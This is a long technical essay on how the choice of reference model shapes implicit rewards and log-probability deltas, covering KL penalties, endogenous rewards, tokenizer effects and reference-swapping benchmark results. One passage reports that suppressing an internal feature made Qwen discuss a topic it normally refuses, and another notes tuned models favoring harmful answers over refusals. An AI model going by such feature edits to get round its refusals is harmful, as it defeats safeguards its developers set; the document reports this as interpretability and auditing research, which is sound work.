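In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe training a model at NVIDIA through eight consecutive reinforcement learning runs with a small KL penalty. As training went on, the penalty could come to dominate the loss, and the updates shrank. In other cases, performance on a set of programming problems suddenly collapsed. In response, they replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model being trained and restarted the optimizer, which let the model keep improving. They describe one reset before the second run and two more during the sixth and seventh.

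Each reset returns the delta in the objective to zero. By the end, the penalty compares the model with a copy from partway through reinforcement learning, so a delta against that copy leaves out everything the model learned in the earlier runs. The researchers also added new tasks and a penalty for answers that failed to end properly, so the rewards changed along with the references. Even what they call their "initial base model" had already learned to reason from the outputs of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

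Other developers drop the KL term, as Ettinger and colleagues did for the reinforcement learning of Olmo 3, so the objective for that stage contains no reference model to subtract. Liu and colleagues argue that the case for dropping the term applies mainly to base models that haven't been through SFT, and that the penalty still helps when training starts from a model that already reasons coherently. Their argument about stability is reasonable, but it means that whether the objective has a reference depends partly on engineering convenience.

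The reference can also change with every batch. *Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) samples several answers to a prompt, scores them and standardizes the scores within the group. The target for the next update is the latest model's distribution over these answers, reweighted by the exponential of the scores. This target is the exact optimum of a KL-penalized objective whose reference is the model that produced the answers. Removing the latest model from the target raised the error rate from 7.4% to above 99% in a test where the model had to produce a sequence of ten tokens and received a reward only if the whole sequence was right.

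Suppose each batch contains one correct and one incorrect answer, which start out equally likely. Their standardized scores are +1 and −1, so the first target makes the correct answer e² (about 7.4) times as likely as the incorrect one. If the model reaches that target and the next batch has the same two answers, the new target makes the correct answer e⁴ (about 55) times as likely. The scores are the same both times, but the difference between the answers' deltas against the starting checkpoint has doubled from 2 to 4. An implicit reward computed against that checkpoint would therefore depend on how long training lasted as well as on the scores.

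Finally, an objective can have several references at once. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) considers a developer who penalizes distance from models q₁, …, q_K, with positive weights α₁, …, α_K that add up to one. (These weights have nothing to do with the α in Goodfire's formula.) Earlier work had used an approximation, but the exact solution needs only a short piece of algebra. The weighted penalty is

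Σ αᵢ KL(p ‖ qᵢ) = E[ log p(y) − Σ αᵢ log qᵢ(y) ]

where E is the average over answers drawn from p. The last sum is the logarithm of the product of the references, each raised to the power of its weight. Let F be the total of that product over all answers, and let

q*(y) = q₁(y)^α₁ × … × q_K(y)^α_K / F

Then the penalty equals KL(p ‖ q*) − log F. Since F doesn't depend on p, the problem is the same as one with the single reference q*, and the best policy is

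p(y) = q*(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In the film example, giving the base model and the checkpoint equal weight makes q* about 21% for "great", 29% for "fine", 21% for "dull" and 29% for "awful". In base 2, the tuned model's deltas against q* are about +1.27, −0.23, −0.73 and −1.23, in the same order. Each is the average of that word's deltas against the two models, shifted by a constant that is the same for all four words. But nobody trained q*, and the tuned model never had that distribution. If a developer used this objective, its reference would therefore differ from the reference given by causal history.

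### When the reference drops out of the update

Even a fixed reference in the loss may have no influence on training. Mao and colleagues point this out about their own code. For each token in a sampled answer, they add β times the following quantity to the loss, averaged over the tokens:

log p(token) − log q(token)

A training step uses only the gradient of the loss, meaning how the loss would change with a small change in the weights. The reference model's weights are fixed, so log q is a constant with zero gradient, and different reference values would produce the same update. Mao and colleagues therefore don't interpret the log-ratio term as pulling the model toward the reference, even though it looks like a KL penalty (the KL divergence is the average of this log-ratio).

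The calculus shows what has gone missing. For a single token, the KL divergence is Σ p log(p/q), and its gradient has two parts:

∇KL = Σ p ∇log p + Σ (∇p) log(p/q)

The gradient has two parts. The first comes from the change in each token's log-ratio, and the second from the change in how often the model produces that token. The first part equals Σ ∇p, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. The reference affects only the second part. But the program treats the sampled tokens as fixed, so it calculates only the first part.

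In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) analyze several ways of coding the penalty and confirm that putting the log-ratio in the loss gives a gradient of zero on average. Putting it in the reward gives the correct gradient, because reinforcement learning multiplies the reward by ∇log p, which recovers the second part. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that putting half the squared log-ratio in the loss also gives the correct gradient, as long as the answers come from the current model. The observation by Mao and colleagues therefore applies to one way of coding the penalty and not to KL penalties in general.

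But the term is zero only on average, so it can still disturb individual updates. Shah and colleagues trained two models on mathematics problems with the log-ratio in the loss, expecting results similar to training without a penalty. Training became unstable at two of the penalty strengths they tried with Qwen2.5-7B, and at all but one with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Mao and colleagues add that the average may not be exactly zero when a program discards unlikely tokens or adjusts for answer length.

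GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt, puts a different term in the loss, q/p − 1 − log(q/p). Its gradient does depend on the reference, but Shah and colleagues show that it differs from the gradient of the intended penalty. For a single token, the average gradient is that of KL(q ‖ p), the divergence in the opposite direction.

This matters for the implicit reward. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* also gives the optimum for a penalty in that opposite direction. With a single reference, it is

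p(y) = β q(y) / (C − r(y))

where C is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r = C − β q/p, which contains the ratio of the two probabilities but not its logarithm. So if training had reached this optimum, β times the delta would rank the answers in the right order but give the wrong distances between them. To find out whether the delta measures the reward that training actually used, we would have to know how the developer coded the penalty as well as which reference the developer chose.

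### What history can answer

The best defense of using an earlier checkpoint as the reference relies on the causal argument rather than the one from the training objective. "What did this stage of training change?" has a definite answer, which we get by subtracting the model at the start of the stage from the model at the end. This works whether or not the loss had a KL term, however the developer coded it and however often the reference changed. Asking about a particular stage also fixes the starting point, so we don't have to go back to the randomly initialized network. Developers can check the answer, as Goodfire did, by retraining from the starting checkpoint with different data, which they can't do with an unrelated model.

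The base model or an earlier checkpoint is often the right reference for auditing. For example, someone worried that DPO has weakened a model's refusals should subtract the checkpoint from just before DPO, and the algebra allows this.

How training changed a model is a different question from what now acts in it. The finished model doesn't use the SFT checkpoint to generate answers, and any KL penalty stopped applying when training ended. Suppose two developers end up with the same weights for the film reviewer, one starting from the base model and the other from the unrelated model. The historical deltas are (+2, +1, −1, −2) for the first and (0, +1, −1, 0) for the second, but the two finished models would give the same answers to every prompt through the same internal processes. If a drive is something at work in the finished model, both models must have the same drives, so neither delta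 can reveal them merely because it is measured from the model's actual starting point.

Real training runs with different starting points would almost never end at identical weights, and a starting point may well leave traces that still affect what the model does. But those traces would be in the finished weights, so researchers have to test the model itself to find them, for example by checking whether it tends to return to its pretraining behavior.

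## The uniform distribution or an unrelated model as the reference

A reference doesn't have to come from the tuned model's own training run. The uniform distribution looks neutral because it involves no training and gives every token the same probability. Another company's model isn't neutral, but subtracting it shows how two finished models differ. With either choice, we don't have to decide how far back in training to go.

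### Subtracting the uniform distribution

If the vocabulary has V tokens, the uniform distribution gives each of them a probability of 1/V, so the delta is

delta(token) = log p(token) + log V

A uniform reference assigns every token the same log-probability, so the delta is the tuned model's log-probability plus a constant, and it ranks the tokens exactly as the tuned model does. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the constant is about 10.8 nats (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm).

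Suppose the base model and the tuned model both give "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of France is". The delta against the base model is zero, because tuning changed nothing here. Against a uniform distribution over a 50,000-token vocabulary, the delta is log(0.9 × 50,000), or about +10.7. If we read this delta as a second drive, that drive strongly favors "Paris", and it also includes everything else the model learned in pretraining, such as correct spelling and subject-verb agreement.

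The film example shows the same thing on a smaller scale. Using base-2 logarithms, the base model's delta against the uniform distribution is (−1, −1, 0, +1) for "great", "fine", "dull" and "awful", so it has a "second drive" towards "awful" before any post-training. Adding the change from tuning, (+2, +1, −1, −2), gives the tuned model's delta of (+1, 0, −1, −1). For "fine", a loss of 1 in pretraining and a gain of 1 in tuning cancel out, so the tuned model's delta shows neither.

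The KL penalty also takes a simpler form. The entropy H(p) of a distribution is the average of −log p, and it is largest when all the outcomes are equally likely. For a single token, the KL divergence from p to the uniform distribution is log V − H(p), so the penalized objective becomes

E[r] + β H(p) − β log V

The last term is a constant, so penalizing distance from the uniform distribution is the same as rewarding entropy, a standard technique in reinforcement learning.

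### The endogenous reward

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, use this entropy-bonus setting to argue that any language model trained on next-token prediction already contains a reward function. They call it the endogenous reward. Their argument starts with a soft Q-function, a score for long-run reward. For an unfinished text s and a possible next token a, Q(s,a) is the reward for writing a now plus everything the best policy can expect to collect afterwards, including the entropy bonus. The best policy is then

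p(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/β) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/β)

where the sum runs over every token b. This is the softmax again, with Q/β in place of the logits.

The next step comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. The method that Li and colleagues build on looks for the Q that maximizes the following quantity, added up over all the tokens the expert wrote:

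Q(s,a) − β log Σ exp(Q(s,b)/β)

Dividing this by β gives the logarithm of the softmax above, which is the log-probability of the expert's token. Next-token prediction maximizes the same quantity, so a trained model's logits, multiplied by β, are a solution to the inverse problem, with the people who wrote the training text as the expert.

To get from Q to a reward, let W(s) be β log Σ exp(Q(s,b)/β), the value of an unfinished text. The reward for writing a token is its Q minus the value of the text that results:

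r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − W(s followed by a) = β log p(a|s) + W(s) − W(s followed by a)

Over a whole answer, the values cancel except for the one at the start, so

r(answer) = β log p(answer) + W(prompt)

The endogenous reward of an answer is β times its log-probability, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. If all answers have the same number of tokens, this equals the implicit reward with the uniform distribution as the reference, up to a constant. Li and colleagues assume equal lengths, padding every answer to a fixed length.

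The proof's more important assumption is that the expert's policy is exactly optimal for some true reward with an entropy bonus. Since the entropy bonus is a KL penalty towards the uniform distribution, the proof assumes a uniform reference and can't be used to justify one. It's also a strong idealization to treat the many people who wrote a pretraining corpus, often with conflicting aims, as one expert pursuing one reward.

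Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, give the more general equation for a KL penalty towards any reference q:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β log q(a|s) + W(s followed by a)

The logits supply Q and W, which fix only the sum of r and β log q, so we can divide that sum between the two terms however we like. Using a uniform q gives the endogenous reward up to a constant per token, and using the base model as q gives the usual delta. The paper concludes that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. This is true even of a network with random weights, so the existence of such a reward is not evidence that training gave the model a goal.

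The reward for a single token also depends on the arbitrary constant in the logits. With β at 1, adding 5 to every logit at one position raises the endogenous reward of the token at that position by 5 and lowers that of the previous token by 5, even though the model's output stays the same.

Li and colleagues accept that the true reward can't be recovered even with full knowledge of the expert's policy, but they prove a weaker result about comparisons between two answers. If the model's log-probability for a token never differs from the expert's by more than ε, the error in the reward for an answer of H tokens is at most βHε, apart from the prompt constant. The error in the reward difference between two such answers is therefore at most 2βHε. The usual formula for converting a reward difference into a preference probability has a slope of at most 1/4, so that probability is off by at most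 βHε/2. With β at 1 and ε at 0.01, this bound reaches 1 for answers of 200 tokens, so it rules nothing out at that length. The bound also depends on the largest error on any token in any context, which may be large for tokens that rarely occur.

A model can also train on its own endogenous reward. With an entropy bonus of the same strength β, the model is already at the optimum, so training changes nothing. Without a bonus or penalty, the best policy always gives the most probable answer. With a KL penalty of strength β that keeps the model close to its starting point, the optimum is the model's original probabilities, squared and rescaled to sum to 1. For the film reviewer, that raises "great" from 50% to about 73% and lowers "dull" and "awful" from 12.5% to about 4.5% each. This can help when the most probable answer is right, and Li and colleagues report gains on mathematics problems.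 They warn that the model could amplify its own biases, since an answer that is common in the training data gets a high reward whether or not it is true.

*LC-ERD* (2026), which builds on the same proof, describes the endogenous reward as capturing the logical consistency of the training data, but the algebra doesn't support such a specific claim. A popular fallacy can have a higher log-probability than a valid argument, in which case it also has a higher endogenous reward.

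### How the tokenizer affects a uniform reference

The uniform distribution gives every token the same probability, but people are usually interested in words and answers, whose probability under this reference depends on how many tokens they contain. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a word stored as one token has a reference log-probability of about −10.8. If the tokenizer splits the same word in two, its log-probability is about −21.6, which makes it 50,000 times less likely.

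Suppose two models each output "freedom" 1% of the time in answer to a question. One writes it as a single token, and the other writes "free" and then "dom". Their deltas against their uniform references are about +6.2 and +17.0, respectively. The second model therefore appears much more inclined to produce the word, although both produce it equally often.

The choice of vocabulary affects the deltas even when every word is a single token. Suppose the film reviewer's vocabulary contains "Awful" as well as "awful", and the tuned model splits the 1/8 probability it gave "awful" between the two spellings. The uniform distribution gives each of the five tokens 1/5, so the two spellings together get 2/5. Their combined delta in base 2 is about −1.68, while the delta for "great" is +1.32. Adding the second spelling has widened the gap between the two words' deltas from 2 to 3.

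Tokenization also affects the tuned model's side of the subtraction. Hayase and colleagues give an example from OLMo 2 1B. After "Hello", the model gives the single token " world" a probability of about 3%, but after "Hello wor", the probability of completing the word with "ld" is only about 0.05%. The model is less likely to finish the word when given more of it because its tokenizer never splits "world" that way in training text. A base model with the same tokenizer should behave much the same way, so subtracting it would remove most of the effect, whereas subtracting the uniform distribution leaves the effect in the delta.

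Converting models to single bytes makes the units the same for every model, but a uniform distribution over bytes is a strong prior in favor of short words. It gives each of the 256 possible bytes a log probability of about −5.5 nats. "Freedom" has three more letters than "love", so if a model were equally likely to say either, the delta for "freedom" would be about 16.6 nats higher.

### Answer length and the missing reference

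Some methods use log p(answer) alone as the score, with no reference. This amounts to setting the reference to 1 for every answer, which isn't a probability distribution because the total is far more than one. The proof that the tuned model is optimal still works, since the reference only has to be positive to cancel. It's tempting to regard the missing reference and the uniform reference as the same thing. For an answer of T tokens, however, the scores are

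no reference: log p(answer)

uniform reference: log p(answer) + T log V

Using a uniform reference adds T log V to an answer's log-probability, where T is the number of tokens in the answer and V is the vocabulary size, so longer answers gain more. Suppose a model gives two answers an average log-probability of −1 per token, and one has 10 tokens while the other has 100. Without a reference, they score −10 and −100, so the short answer scores 90 higher. With a uniform reference over 50,000 tokens, they score about 98 and 982, so the long answer scores 884 higher. The same model therefore appears to favour short answers without a reference and long answers with a uniform one.

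The reversal happens because each additional token lowers log p(answer) or leaves it unchanged. With the uniform reference, each token also adds 10.8, so the score rises whenever the token's probability exceeds 1 in 50,000, which is true of nearly every token in ordinary text. The KL penalty also increases by 10.8 per token, cancelling this addition, so the tuned model is the optimum in both cases.

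Ordinary answers are also extremely unlikely under the uniform reference. If one of the 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary marks the end of the answer, uniform sampling produces about 50,000 tokens of random fragments on average and stops within the first 100 only about once in 500 attempts.

Whether padding is counted determines how the endogenous reward treats length. The model assigns each padding token a probability of 1, so the token adds zero to log p. Under the uniform distribution, each padding token still adds log V, so the reference contributes the same total to every padded answer. The ranking is therefore the same as with no reference, and it favors the shorter of two answers with the same average log-probability.

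### The reward that would turn Gemma into Llama

Comparing two language models avoids the strangest features of the uniform distribution because both models write recognizable text. Christian and colleagues asked what reward would turn Google's Gemma 2 2B into Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, following up an earlier finding about reward models, which developers build from language models. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a reward model built on Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

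Psychologists distinguish agency from communion. Agency words concern individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom", while communion words concern relationships, such as "love" and "friends". Across ten leading reward models and 27 positively worded questions, the models built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those built on Gemma did. The pattern reversed on 27 other questions, which asked about the worst thing. The log-probabilities of the underlying language models had the same pattern, in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions.

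The researchers then computed an implicit reward, with the instruction-tuned Gemma as the reference. They weighted the log-ratio by the two models' average probability, so that junk tokens wouldn't dominate the ranking:

score = ½ (p_Gemma + p_Llama) × (log p_Llama − log p_Gemma)

If a junk token has a probability of one in a million under Llama and one in a billion under Gemma, its weighted score is about 0.0000035. A plausible word with probabilities of 40% and 20% scores about 0.21, even though its log-ratio is a tenth as large.

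The researchers tested this score on an altered Gemma. They paired ten words about authority, including "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty", with 36 versions of the question about the greatest thing, and fine-tuned the model on the resulting 360 examples for 50 passes. On nine held-out versions of the question, the altered model always answered with one of the ten words. The researchers compared eight ways of scoring the difference. When they formatted the questions as in training, four of the eight, including the weighted score, ranked all ten words at the top. Without that formatting, only weighting by the altered model's probability did as well. They chose the average because swapping the models then reverses the ranking and changes nothing else.

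This was a reasonable check that the score can find a known difference, but an easy one, because the researchers had used heavy training to produce the change. It also compared a model with its own descendant, so the difference had a single known cause, unlike the difference between Gemma and Llama.

The weighting also has a drawback, because the weighted score is no longer the reward for which Llama would be the optimum. In the film example, the weighted scores of the tuned model against the base model are about (+0.63, +0.19, −0.19, −0.63) in base 2. If we reweight the base model by those scores, "awful" is still the most likely word at 37%, and "great" has only 22%, compared with 50% in the tuned model. We can use the weighted score to see which words account for most of the visible difference between two models, but we need the unweighted delta to convert one model into the other.

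For the original question, Christian and colleagues ranked the 85,517 tokens that both vocabularies contain. "Freedom" had the highest score. "Love" came second from the bottom, above only the marker that opens bold text. They repeated the comparison with larger Gemma models as the reference and the same Llama model:

| Reference | "Freedom" | "Love" | Bold marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.504 | −0.386 | −0.506 |
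| Gemma 2 9B | +0.830 | −0.620 | −0.007 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +1.294 | −0.644 | −0.001 |

Llama's probability of saying "Freedom" is the same in all three rows, but the word's score more than doubles because the larger Gemma models give it a lower probability. The bold marker shows the problem more clearly. In the first row, Llama appears to avoid bold text more than anything else, but this effect almost disappears in the other two rows, even though Llama is unchanged.

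Other high scores are hard to interpret as values. The second- and third-highest tokens in the first comparison were "That" and "Un", which presumably begin longer answers. A ranking of first tokens combines differences in what the models value with differences in how they start a reply.

Nevertheless, the contrast between "Freedom" and "Love" was consistent. The researchers compared every Gemma 2 model from 2B to 27B with every Llama 3 model from 1B to 70B, all instruction-tuned, and "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairs. "Love" was always one of the two lowest-scoring tokens, and "Freedom" was among the highest in 17 pairs. The gap grew with the size of the Gemma model and, with one exception, with the size of the Llama model. Each model appears in several pairs, so the 21 comparisons aren't independent, but a quirk of one model can't explain the result.

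Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same data and settings for both. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. In a separate series, they needed roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate it. I think these experiments are better evidence about the models themselves than the implicit reward is, because the differences persisted through real training.

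These results still concern a difference between two models. Llama leans towards agency only by comparison with Gemma. The reward models built on Llama averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, while those built on Gemma averaged 5 and 0.

Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen, a third model family, leaned even further towards communion than those built on Gemma. If the underlying language models differ in the same way, Gemma would appear to lean towards communion when Llama is the reference and towards agency when Qwen is the reference.

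With a base model as the reference, the delta at least records a change that took place during training, even if the implicit reward played no part in causing it. Llama was not trained from Gemma, so the implicit reward from Gemma to Llama only describes how two separately developed models differ.

### Comparing models with different tokenizers

Comparing only shared tokens works for one-word answers but is less suitable for longer text, where the two models may split the same sentence into different tokens. The byte conversion by Hayase and colleagues handles these differences. For a text such as "hypot", their program finds every valid token sequence that starts with those letters and whose final token ends at or after the "t". It groups these sequences by the byte that comes next and adds up the model's probabilities in each group. Two models with different vocabularies then each have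 a distribution over the same 256 bytes, so we can subtract one from the other.

Another approach compares the models' internal activations instead of their output probabilities. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a method that sorts features into those that two models share and those that only one has. Comparing Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the researchers found a feature in Qwen for rhetoric aligned with the Chinese Communist Party. When they suppressed it, Qwen discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to discuss. They also found an "American exceptionalism" feature in Llama. Amplifying it produced assertions of American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect. Anthropic notes that the method doesn't determine where such features came from, so they could be deliberate or accidental.

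### Subtracting a weaker model on purpose

In contrastive decoding, the reference is a model whose faults the developer wants to remove. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) subtracts the log-probabilities of a small "amateur" model from those of a large "expert" and searches for text with a high total difference. In one pairing, the expert has 13 billion parameters and the amateur 125 million. Small models are more prone to repetition and drifting off topic, so the subtraction penalizes these faults. In one example, the expert tended to repeat "Hawaii" and "Honolulu" and gave the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1, but the subtraction strongly favored it.

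This method can also give junk tokens high log-ratios. In the same example, the token "NetMessage" had a probability of about 3 in a billion under the expert and far less under the amateur, which gave it the highest log-ratio, 10.6. The method therefore keeps only tokens at least a tenth as likely under the expert as its top token. Unlike the weighting for Gemma and Llama, this rule removes unlikely tokens entirely and leaves the log-ratios of the others unchanged.

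The rule also preserves easy choices. After "unic", the expert and the amateur both give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, to complete "unicorn". The log-ratio is only 0.0006, so bad continuations could outrank "orn", but the rule leaves it as the only candidate. Against a uniform distribution over 50,000 tokens, "orn" would have a delta of about 10.8. Most of that delta reflects the expert's knowledge of how to spell "unicorn", which nearly cancels out when the amateur is the reference. If the amateur is uniform, contrastive decoding searches for the expert's most probable text.

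*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) points out that the log-ratio in contrastive decoding is the implicit reward up to a scaling factor. In that paper's experiments, the two models are the same small model before and after DPO, so the log-ratio describes a training stage. The log-ratio between the 13-billion-parameter expert and the 125-million-parameter amateur doesn't, because the expert wasn't trained from the amateur. The formula is the same in both cases, so we need to know how the models were trained to tell whether the log-ratio describes a training stage.

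How closely the two models are related also affects the quality of the result. *EpiCoDe* (2025) treats each model's logit as an ideal value plus a random error, and combines them as (1+λ) times the strong model's logit minus λ times the weak model's. The ideal value survives intact, and the remaining error is

(1+λ) × strong error − λ × weak error

Suppose λ is 1 and the weak model's errors are typically twice as large as the strong model's. If the errors are perfectly correlated, they cancel. If they are independent, the variance of the combined error is eight times that of the strong model alone. A closely related reference can therefore remove errors it shares with the strong model, while an unrelated one may add its own.

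Developers can also create a reference by removing information from a single model. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews several such methods and observes that different references measure different things. Rerunning the model without a supplied passage measures what the passage contributed, while comparing the final layer with an earlier one measures how the prediction developed inside the network. If the passage contains a wrong date, that date may be the token that gains most from the passage. Subtracting the prediction made without the passage then makes the answer more faithful to the passage but less accurate.

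## Experiments in which the reference was swapped

The additive identity holds for every reference, so researchers can instead test whether a delta is useful for some purpose, such as ranking answers. If they keep the tuned model fixed and change only the reference, any change in accuracy comes from the reference.

### The scoring test

The test uses a DPO model as a reward model. Each item has a prompt and two answers, one labelled as better. The model gets an item right if the better answer has the higher delta. Random guessing would score 50%.

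In the film example, suppose the labels prefer "great" to "fine" and "dull" to "awful". The delta against the base model ranks both pairs correctly. The delta against the checkpoint ranks the first pair correctly and ties on the second, as do the tuned model's own probabilities with no reference. The delta against the unrelated model ranks both pairs incorrectly. If the labels were reversed, the unrelated model would be the best reference. The tuned model is the same in every case, so the test measures how well a given delta agrees with a given set of labels.

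### Benchmarks from 2024

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, a collection of such pairs. Its chat section has fairly easy comparisons, while its hard chat section has trick questions and answers that look alike. In the safety section, the preferred responses refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones that contain alarming words. The reasoning section pairs correct mathematics and code with faulty versions.

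The researchers scored 14 DPO models with a reference and then without one, using only the tuned model's log-probability (which, for answers of different lengths, isn't the same as using a uniform reference). Four of the models show the range of results:

| Model | Average with reference | Average without | Change in chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 82.2 | 64.2 | −6.4 | −28.5 | −35.3 | −1.6 |
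| Tulu-2-DPO-13B | 78.8 | 62.9 | −10.3 | −19.0 | −36.5 | +2.2 |
| Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO | 78.0 | 62.5 | −6.1 | −21.2 | −48.7 | +13.7 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 71.3 | 66.8 | +35.8 | −29.9 | −27.9 | +3.9 |

All 14 models lost accuracy overall and on both safety and hard chat. But on reasoning, 11 improved and the other three lost at most 1.6 points.

Without a reference, the score favors short answers. This bias probably doesn't explain the overall drop, since Lambert and colleagues designed the benchmark so that the better answer is usually about as long as the other one or shorter. It also can't explain all of Tulu's 36.5-point loss on safety. The model should answer only about a third of the prompts in that section, so some of the loss must come from dangerous requests. On the requests it lost, the tuned model's own probabilities favored a harmful answer over a refusal, although the delta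 had ranked the two correctly.

Qwen's gain of 35.8 points on chat may simply mean that the benchmark had subtracted the wrong reference model. Qwen's developers said they had used DPO but did not clearly document the reference. With the reference the benchmark used, Qwen scored only 53.6% on the leaderboard's chat category, barely better than guessing. But Mixtral's results look like those of the other models, even though its reference was also undocumented.

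Lambert and colleagues also deliberately used the wrong reference, a similar but different base model, and accuracy fell to about chance. They give no figures for this, so it's weaker evidence than the table. The result is plausible, though, because changing the reference adds the disagreement between the two base models to the delta, and small disagreements add up over a long answer. If the two models disagree about the odds between two 300-token answers by 0.1 nats per token, the total is 30 nats. That would reverse the ranking if DPO had moved the odds by only 10 nats in the other direction.

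Removing the reference caused a smaller loss of accuracy on a second benchmark. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) scored four DPO models trained on different preference datasets, using the SFT model Tulu-2-13B as the reference. Without the reference, their average accuracies fell from 62.1% to 54.4%, 59.9% to 53.6%, 58.8% to 44.6% and 57.5% to 47.8%. Conventional reward models trained on the same data scored between 52.2% and 60.1%, and the paper attributes the DPO models' advantage over them to the reference.

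Length is a larger problem here. For each prompt, *RM-Bench* has a correct and an incorrect answer in each of three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Of the nine possible comparisons, three have the correct answer in a shorter style, three in a longer style, and three in the same style as the incorrect answer. If the shorter style always won, the model would get exactly three of the six comparisons between different styles right. Its total accuracy would be between 33% and 67%, depending on the three same-style comparisons.

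In the chat section, concise answers average 40 tokens and detailed ones more than 350, so length probably decided most mixed comparisons there. Subtracting a reference removes much of this effect, because a long answer also has a low log-probability under the reference. Part of the 6 to 14 point drop without the reference therefore comes from losing this length correction, but we can't tell from these averages how large that part is.

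### Removing the reference in mathematics

Later in 2024, Yuan, Li and colleagues found in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels* that the reference made little difference on math problems. They sampled eight solutions to each of about 33,000 problems from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, checked the final answers, and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. They then trained the same Llama model on the pairs with DPO, once with the original Llama as the reference and once without a reference in the loss.

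They then used each trained model to choose among solutions written by three other models, which they call generation models. For each of 500 test problems, the generation model wrote up to 64 solutions. The trained model scored every step, each solution received the score of its worst step, and the solution with the highest score became the answer. The accuracies with 64 solutions were:

| Reference in training | Reference in scoring | Mistral 7B solutions | Llama 8B solutions | Llama 70B solutions |
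|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 |
| Yes | No | 27.8 | 57.6 | 73.2 |
| No | Yes | 28.4 | 57.6 | 73.2 |
| No | No | 25.6 | 58.2 | 74.0 |
| Original Llama, without this training | No | 18.4 | 52.2 | 71.0 |

Removing the reference lowered accuracy on the weakest model's solutions and slightly raised it on the other two models' solutions. One percentage point is five problems, so most of these differences are too small to mean much. Averaged over 4, 16 and 64 solutions, the model with the reference in both places scored 50.4%, compared with 45.8% for the original Llama ranking solutions by its own log-probabilities.

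Yuan and colleagues attribute the result to the quality of the reference. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been preference-tuned, and it tends to give good steps a high probability and bad steps a low one. Subtracting its log-probabilities therefore lowers the scores of good steps and raises those of bad ones. They argue that this is useful in reinforcement learning, where it prevents further training on steps the model already handles well, but unhelpful for picking the best of several finished solutions.

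### Why the results differ

The two sets of results are compatible if we ask how the reference itself would rank the answers. For a better answer w and a worse answer l,

log[p(w)/p(l)] = delta(w) − delta(l) + log[q(w)/q(l)]

Scoring without a reference uses the left side, and scoring with one uses only the difference between the deltas. Dropping the reference from the score therefore adds the reference's ranking back in. This helps if the reference tends to favor the answers labelled better, and hurts if it tends to favor the others. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) separates the DPO loss in the same way and describes the reference's part as a constant offset for each pair.

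Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured these quantities on pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 judged the answers. They trained an SFT version of Mistral 7B with different strengths of the KL penalty, using the SFT model as the reference, and measured how often each score favored the better answer:

| β | Delta | Tuned model's own probability |
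|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 50.0% | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 74.4% | 51.3% |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% |

The SFT model assigned the worse answer a higher probability more often than the better one. With β at 0.1, the DPO model's own probabilities were still no better than guessing at identifying the better answer, although its delta was right 71.8% of the time. As β fell, the tuned model moved further from the reference, and the gap between the accuracy of its probabilities and that of its delta shrank to about 6 points.

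Suppose a harmful answer is 100 times as likely as a refusal under the reference, and DPO reduces this to 10 times. The delta is then 10 times higher for the refusal, so the pair passes the scoring test, but the tuned model is still more likely to give the harmful answer. Many of the safety pairs in RewardBench may be like this.

Yuan and colleagues used the same β of 0.05 that produced a 23-point gap for Liu, Liu and Cohan, so the strength of the penalty can't by itself explain the difference between the two studies. I think how well the reference ranks responses matters more, since the original Llama could already pick out good mathematics solutions, while Mistral's SFT model ranked the UltraFeedback pairs worse than chance. The reasoning gains in RewardBench also fit this explanation, because a model that has learned to write correct code should already give many faulty versions a lower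 probability. However, the studies also differ in their training data and in how they combine token scores. A cleaner test would be to score the same tuned model on several sets of labels and check whether the loss from removing the reference depends on how well the reference ranks each set.

### Changing the reference during training

Other experiments change the reference in the training objective, which produces a different tuned model each time. They show which reference is useful for training, but not which one gives the right decomposition of an existing model.

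*sDPO* (2024) compared three references for training two 7-billion-parameter SFT models on UltraFeedback: the SFT model itself, a stronger 70-billion-parameter model, and a 7-billion-parameter model already tuned on preferences. The already tuned model gave the best results, ahead of the much larger one. Liu, Liu and Cohan also found that stronger references helped only when they were compatible with the model in training. Compatibility probably came from a similar architecture or similar pretraining data, but it did not require the same tokenizer.

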